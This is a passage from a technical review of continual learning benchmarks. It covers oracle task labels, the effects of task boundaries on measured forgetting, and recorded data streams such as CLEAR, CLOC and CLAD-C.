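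Verma and colleagues compared twelve methods that store no patient images. The best reached 62.0 percent accuracy on the retinal scans, compared with 90.8 percent for joint training. On slides of colon tissue, the best reached 66.8 percent, compared with 89.3 percent. A high task-incremental score would not help a clinic, because nobody could supply the task label before making the diagnosis.

### Commands and chosen adapters

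The person giving a command can also supply the task label, as with Douillard and Lesort's walking and jumping robot. But that person can give the wrong command or ask for something the robot has never learned. Similarly, if a product lets users load an adapter from a menu, they could choose the wrong one or make a request that no adapter fits. The product would need a way to respond to such requests.

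These cases are hypothetical. Martínez, Costa and Parada (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression*, call task-incremental learning common in "multipurpose systems", but their experiment uses two tracks in a driving simulator. None of the studies discussed here documents a deployed robot or adapter product that receives its task label this way, and the medical studies don't follow a single continually trained network with a supplied label into routine clinical use.

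### A label that is right 90 percent of the time

Suppose a system normally receives a task label but the label is wrong for one image in ten. Experience replay on Split CIFAR-100 scores 76.4 percent with a perfect label and 37.6 percent in the class-incremental setting. Assume that:

- the tasks share no classes;
- the system considers only the classes of the task named by the label;
- label errors are unrelated to how difficult an image is.

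A wrong label then always produces a wrong answer, so the expected accuracy is the label's accuracy times the task-incremental score, or 0.9 × 76.4 = 68.8 percent.

A missing label does less harm if the system also has a class-incremental model to fall back on. If one label in ten is missing and the rest are right, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 76.4 + 0.1 × 37.6, or 72.5 percent.

| Label | Expected accuracy |
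|---|---|
| Always right | 76.4% |
| Missing for 10% of images | 72.5% |
| Wrong for 10% of images | 68.8% |
| Never available | 37.6% |

Using an unreliable label here is better than ignoring it as long as the label is right more than about 49 percent of the time (37.6 divided by 76.4). But a wrong label does about twice as much harm as a missing one, so a router may do better if it leaves doubtful cases unlabeled.

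In practice, label errors may well be related to the image. Tariq and colleagues found seven mislabelled side views of the knee, and five of them had an unusual beam direction. Accuracy would stay at 76.4 percent if the wrong labels all fell on images the model would misclassify anyway, and would drop to 66.4 percent if they all fell on images it would otherwise classify correctly. If the errors all came from one clinic that supplied a tenth of the images, accuracy for that clinic would be zero, but the overall average could still be 68.8 percent.

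When tasks share the same possible answers, a wrong task label doesn't always produce a wrong answer. For the first new group in Karani and colleagues' experiment, suppose the label is right 90 percent of the time and otherwise selects one of the three earlier settings at random. The average Dice score falls only from 0.84 to 0.79, although the one scan in ten with a wrong label has an expected score of just 0.31.

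### When the score is a fair estimate

A task-incremental score is a fair estimate of performance in use under these conditions:

- The label is available before the model answers, and obtaining it doesn't require knowing the answer.
- Users only need the model to choose among the answers within one task.
- The label is almost always right, or the test includes wrong and missing labels at realistic rates.
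- The system can recognize inputs from no known task, or another safeguard keeps them out.
- The test divides the data into tasks in the same way as the real application, since smaller tasks leave fewer answers to choose from.

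## What benchmark reviews and recorded data streams show

A class-incremental test withholds the task label but still divides the data into tasks. The researcher decides which classes belong together and when each task ends, and usually makes sure that no class returns in a later task. A good score without the label may therefore depend on conditions that a deployed system would not encounter.

In *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022) call this arrangement the "default scenario" and warn that methods can exploit it. For example, a network that is learning 2s and 3s can heavily penalize any answer of "0" or "1", because no image in the current task shows either digit. If 0s and 1s could appear at any time, doing this would be harmful. They also note that researchers often tune settings such as the strength of EWC's penalty using data from every task, which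 a system that really learned in sequence would not have yet.

Artificial tasks can also make a test too hard. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, argue that the world tends to change smoothly, and that smooth change lets a model carry over more of what it knows than sudden change does. So a class-incremental score could overestimate or underestimate a model's performance in use.

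### How often papers use each setting

In *CLAD*, Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022) come closest to counting how often researchers use each kind of experiment. They searched the 2021 proceedings of three large conferences for titles containing words such as "continual" or "forget", and found 60 relevant papers with 188 classification experiments. In 90 percent of the experiments, researchers divided an ordinary dataset into tasks with separate classes. In 8.5 percent, the classes stayed the same and only the inputs changed. The remaining 1.5 percent, or about three experiments, included more gradual changes.

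This count groups experiments by their data, regardless of whether the model was given the task label at test time. The 90 percent can therefore include task-incremental experiments, since Split CIFAR-100 has separate classes in each task either way. The figures don't show how many published results depend on the model having that label. They also cover only one year, and mostly computer vision.

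*An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 109 articles and divided the field differently, into problems with new examples of known classes, new classes, or both. It describes the last kind as the most common in real environments. If this is right, almost none of the 188 experiments covered that kind.

### What boundaries do for a method during training

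EWC measures the importance of each weight when a task ends, so it depends on a correct signal that the task is over. If a network learns 0s and 1s and then 2s and 3s, but the signal that the first task has ended comes halfway through the second, the network will already have lost part of what it knew about 0s and 1s. EWC would then measure importance on the wrong digits and hold the weights near values that had already drifted from those learned for the first task.

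*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses of task boundaries. Learning without forgetting saves a copy of the network at each boundary for later comparison. Replay methods may use boundaries to decide which examples enter or leave the memory. A class-incremental network may use them to add outputs for new classes.

Some methods also use task boundaries to set which outputs are active. If the network switches off the outputs for 0 and 1 while it learns 2s and 3s, training on the new images can't directly lower the old digits' scores. Other methods add a new group of units to the network whenever a task begins.

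Replay can work without task boundaries by using reservoir sampling. If the memory has room for k examples, the system stores the first k, then stores each later example i with probability k/i, replacing a randomly chosen one in memory. At any point, every example seen so far has the same chance of being in memory. With room for 1,000 examples and 50,000 seen, that chance is 2 percent.

Giving every photograph an equal chance of selection is not always best. Lin, Shi and colleagues tried favouring recent photographs in a stream that spans a decade. With pretrained features, this raised accuracy on the next period's photographs from 89.5 to 90.9 percent.

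### Learning without boundaries

Task-free learning removes both the task labels and the boundaries from training. Some task-free methods then try to find the boundaries themselves. Kirichenko, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021), in *Task-agnostic Continual Learning with Hybrid Probabilistic Models*, do this with HCL, a model that estimates how probable each batch of data is. HCL tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a statistic S, such as the log-likelihood, over recent batches. It detects a change of task when

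|S − μ| > λσ

where λ sets how unusual a batch has to be. If μ is −100, σ is 2 and λ is 3, a batch with a log-likelihood of −115 counts as a change. HCL then checks whether the batch looks normal for an earlier task. If it does, HCL returns to that task, and otherwise it starts a new one. The rule also reacts to values that are too high, because a model trained on pictures of clothing can give handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing itself.

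This rule could miss a slow change, because μ would drift along with the data. Korte and colleagues also point out that the researcher still has to choose a criterion for what counts as a change, and different criteria produce different boundaries in the same stream. Other methods don't look for boundaries. The one in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, for example, combines reservoir sampling with a penalty on changes to the network's earlier outputs.

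To cover streams without clear boundaries, van de Ven and colleagues describe the data stream separately from the setting. In their formula, example i at step t comes from a mixture of tasks:

e_t[i] ~ Σ_c p_c^(t,i) D_c

Here D_c is the distribution of data in task c, and p_c^(t,i) is the probability that this example comes from it. With two tasks, the probability of drawing from the second might change in any of these ways:

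| Kind of stream | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradual change | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Returning tasks | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Any of these streams can go with any of the three settings.

The same scheme covers mixtures of settings, such as the chest imaging problem from the COVID-19 pandemic. Each changing factor, here the diagnoses and the scanning protocols, is a separate dimension of the task. Tasks can also form a continuum, as in a stream of digits rotated by arbitrary angles. The sum in the formula then becomes an integral, and a task label would be an angle.

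Task-free training fits domain-incremental learning most easily, because new class labels would reveal a change of task. Bagus and colleagues think engineers should use whatever task information is available, because solving a harder problem than necessary is inefficient.

### Cutting one stream in different ways

Boundaries can change a measured result even if the model never uses them. Suppose a model trains on four weeks of data, and a researcher records these invented accuracies:

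| Test data | After week 1 | After week 2 | After week 3 | After week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Week 2 | – | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| Week 3 | – | – | 90 | 75 |
| Week 4 | – | – | – | 90 |

If each week is a task, accuracy on the first three tasks falls by 30, 30 and 15 points after the model has learned them, so average forgetting is 25 points. If each task lasts two weeks, there is only one earlier task. The model's average accuracy on that task is 80 percent when the task ends and 60 percent at the end of the stream, so forgetting is 20 points. The model and its final average accuracy of 71.25 percent are the same in both cases.

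Korte and colleagues predict that, for any method that ignores boundaries, where the researcher cuts the stream affects forgetting and transfer but not accuracy. When a method uses the boundaries, its accuracy can change too.

They also trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another small network, the teacher, whose weights moved smoothly along a fixed path. They divided 10,000 training examples equally among 5, 10 or 50 tasks, which kept the number of training steps constant. With more tasks, the student's final errors were larger on tasks that differed from the last one and smaller on tasks that resembled it, even if it had learned those tasks much earlier. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed this pattern. Shuffling them removed any link between a task's place on the path and how well the student remembered it.

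The student used ordinary training, with nothing that responded to task boundaries, so by Korte and colleagues' prediction its errors should not have depended on how the change was divided into tasks. They did, probably because each task used the teacher at a single point on its path, so the student learned from five versions of the teacher in one condition and 50 in another. The experiment shows that the way researchers turn a continuous change into tasks affects what a model retains, but it does not isolate the effect of moving boundaries within identical data.

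Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, came closer to that by cutting one recorded stream in three ways. The stream contains 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech university's internet provider. From the previous two days of data, a model had to predict the average duration of network connections in the next ten minutes, for 100 busy addresses. The researchers used tasks of 9, 30 and 44 days, with the same model and training budget. These are the mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

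| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |

EWC is the worst of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the best with 44-day tasks. Measured forgetting also changes with task length. Sequential training appears to forget almost nothing with 30-day tasks, where its error on earlier tasks ends only 0.11 above its lowest earlier value, but the rise is 5.71 with 44-day tasks. The methods receive no task label at test time, so the results would still vary with task length if every paper stopped using oracles.

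The large jump in error between the columns is harder to interpret because Filat and colleagues divided each task's target values by the largest value in that task's training data, so the three columns use different scales. Comparisons within a column are safer, but the methods differ by less than one unit in the first two columns, and the results table doesn't include the spread between repeated runs. The reversal between EWC and sequential training is the best evidence here, because EWC leads by 3.4 units with 44-day tasks. The experiment covers one kind of data and four methods.

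Filat and colleagues also propose checking a division before training by shifting each boundary by up to a day and measuring how much the differences between tasks change. On average, the 9-day division was the most sensitive (0.12), followed by the 30-day (0.08) and 44-day (0.06) divisions. But the 44-day division, though the least sensitive, had by far the highest errors and the most forgetting under sequential training. A low score therefore suggests that small boundary shifts matter little, but it does not show that the division gives a typical result.

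### What benchmarks specify

Korte and colleagues then reviewed 14 benchmarks to see which details their designs specify. They chose the benchmarks as illustrations, so the review can't show how common each practice is. Each design determined whether the model receives the task identity and whether anything signals a change of task, but the benchmark's description did not always include this. For example, they inferred it for Permuted MNIST from the shared output layer.

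Researchers run Split CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task and usually group the classes at random, so two papers that report results on it may have used different tasks. Most benchmark designs also include no measure of how similar the tasks are. The robot benchmark Continual World is an exception. It reports how much learning one task helps with each of the others, but these results depend on the agent used to measure them.

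This makes the task label one of the easier differences to check between two evaluations. Two class-incremental scores can still be impossible to compare if one test grouped similar classes together and the other separated them.

### Streams recorded from the world

Recorded data avoids some of these choices because the order of events comes from outside the benchmark. This table compares Split CIFAR-100 with four datasets that researchers built to be more realistic:

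| Data | Do classes recur? | How the data change | Boundaries in training | Task identity at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | No | Suddenly | Given | Given or withheld |
| CORe50 | In some versions | Suddenly, between sessions | Given | Withheld |
| CLEAR | Yes | Gradually, over a decade | Given | Withheld |
| CLOC | Yes | Gradually | None | None |
| CLAD-C | Yes, with gaps | Gradually and suddenly | None | None |

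**CORe50** is the least natural of the four. Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) designed it for robot vision and tested baseline methods on it in several continual learning settings. It contains 164,866 images of 50 household objects, filmed in 11 sessions with different lighting and backgrounds (*CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition*, 2020). In one version, the same objects return in each new session, which makes the problem domain-incremental. Other versions introduce new objects. Lin, Shi and colleagues object that the people who filmed the objects staged these changes, so the sequence does not show how a real environment changes.

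CLEAR uses photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The model always chooses among the same 11 classes, including computers, cameras and buses, but their appearance changes with technology and fashion. The researchers divided the labelled photographs into ten periods and told the model during training when each one ended.

EWC does far better here than in the class-incremental tests. Without pretraining, its accuracy was 76.6 percent on the current period and 76.5 percent on earlier ones, so it forgot almost nothing. Experience replay reached 79.3 percent on earlier periods, only 2.8 points higher. On Split CIFAR-100, replay led EWC by 29 points in the class-incremental setting and 17 in the domain-incremental one. EWC can therefore work well without the task label if the classes stay the same and the images change slowly. However, the penalty may not be the reason EWC forgot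 so little. There may have been little to forget, and the main results do not include a network trained in sequence without protection to check this.

Lin, Shi and colleagues were more concerned that most evaluations give a model a different unrealistic advantage by testing it on data from the same period as its training data. A deployed model has to handle later data. When they tested EWC on the following period instead, its accuracy fell from 76.6 to 74.3 percent. They propose testing a model on each new period's photographs before training on them, which leaves more data for both purposes but no photographs held out from training to measure forgetting.

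Pretraining mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers trained a feature extractor on 700,000 earlier photographs without labels, and then trained only a linear classifier on its features. EWC, synaptic intelligence, learning without forgetting, experience replay and A-GEM all scored between 91.6 and 91.9 percent on the current period.

**CLOC** is much larger, with about 39 million photographs ordered by timestamp. The model predicts which of 712 regions of the world each one shows. According to *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022), the photographs span 2004 to 2014 and their content shifts gradually. In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), Prabhu, Cai and colleagues go through the stream one image at a time and test the model on the next image.

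This order can make the test easier. Someone who uploads holiday photographs will probably upload several from the same place, so the previous image's region may be a good guess for the next. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that the original study of CLOC also used a version without some of these short-term correlations, whereas recent papers mostly use the unfiltered stream. Sorting test images by task gives a similar advantage, but here the users' uploads create the grouping.

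*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) also uses CLOC, to test methods without assuming they have unlimited time to train. The stream keeps moving while the model trains, so a slow method falls behind. Under this rule, a simple baseline beat the leading continual learning methods.

CLAD-C uses images from cameras on cars in Chinese cities. Verwimp and colleagues cut 22,249 objects out of the images and arranged them in chronological order, covering three days and nights. The model sorts them into six classes, such as cars, pedestrians and tricycles. Daylight fades gradually, but a car can move from a city street to a highway almost at once. Every class except cars disappears from the stream for a while.

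The researchers tested the model at each change between day and night and averaged its accuracy over the classes, so that the many cars did not dominate the score. Sequential training averaged 36.8 percent, and replay with 1,000 stored objects averaged 53.5 percent. The replay method also added extra examples of rare classes to each batch. Its 16.7-point lead therefore reflects both remembering earlier data and balancing the classes better, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

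### Why these streams resemble domain-incremental learning

In CLEAR, CLOC and CLAD-C, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change. For example, a model may have to recognize buses in photographs from different years, or pedestrians both by day and at night. A companion benchmark, CLAD-D, is domain-incremental by design. A model learns to find objects in city streets by day, on highways, at night and in rain, and is not told during testing which of these conditions an image shows.

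Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that domain-incremental learning may be the least studied of the three settings, and they hope that more realistic datasets will revive interest in it. Its 8.5 percent share in Verwimp and colleagues' count is consistent with that suggestion. Alfarra, Cai and colleagues extend the setting to labelling every pixel of an image, with limited computation and no information about task boundaries.

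Classes recur in these datasets partly by design, since CLEAR uses concepts that existed throughout the decade and CLOC has a fixed list of regions. The datasets therefore don't show that new classes are rare in the world. In CLAD-C, a class that has been missing for hours can return, which Verwimp and colleagues treat as a mixture of class- and domain-incremental learning. *Wanderlust* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) contains a similar mixture in video recorded from one person's point of view. New kinds of object appear as they would in daily life, while the surroundings change as the person travels.

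### Whether to move beyond incremental classification

Even on a recorded stream, the model usually has to choose one class from a list. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) that methods designed for this problem may fail on others. Van de Ven and Tuytelaars, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to define the three settings in 2022.

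One of their examples is recognizing facial expressions from 12 groups of muscles, each either active or inactive. Treating each combination as a class would give 2¹², or 4,096, classes, and 32 groups would give about 4.3 billion. The replay method iCaRL stores examples that represent the average of each class, but with so many classes, most would have no examples to average.

In a second example, a robot arm must keep its hand on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid a collision. A position close to two safe ones can be unsafe. On a sphere of radius 1, the points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are both on the surface, but the point halfway between them is only 0.71 from the centre. EWC's penalty is based on the assumption that a small change does little harm, but a penalty that only keeps outputs close to their old values does not guarantee that they stay on the surface.

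In the third example, a robot pushes closed boxes whose contents are arranged differently, so each box has its own centre of mass. The robot has to use the way a box moves to infer where to push it. The centre of mass can be anywhere within a range, so there is no natural list of task labels for an oracle to choose from. Many methods predict a task number and load the matching part of a network, but doing so here would require someone to divide the range arbitrarily. Some forgetting may be desirable if the robot's old behaviour was based on too few examples.

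Mitchell and colleagues' last example is a strategy game in which players build walls against an early attack that rarely happens. A memory of past games may contain few such attacks, so it may not preserve the reason for building the walls.

These are arguments from examples, and the paper does not test how badly existing methods would do on them. It also acknowledges that the standard tests are simple, transparent and easy to reproduce.

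A stronger argument for controlled tests than convenience is that they can isolate the difficulties of each setting, which is how Van de Ven and colleagues defend the split datasets. This control let them connect EWC's collapse to the need to distinguish classes from different tasks. On CLAD-C, by contrast, a low score could come from darkness, rare classes or the return of a class after a long gap. Korte and colleagues criticize many benchmarks for specifying too little, but still credit split and permuted datasets with much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting.

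Recorded streams could provide the same kind of control if researchers changed one condition at a time. Lin, Shi and colleagues point out that CLEAR would become class-incremental if different classes appeared in different periods. Comparing that version with the original would show how much difficulty new classes add when the photographs also change over time.
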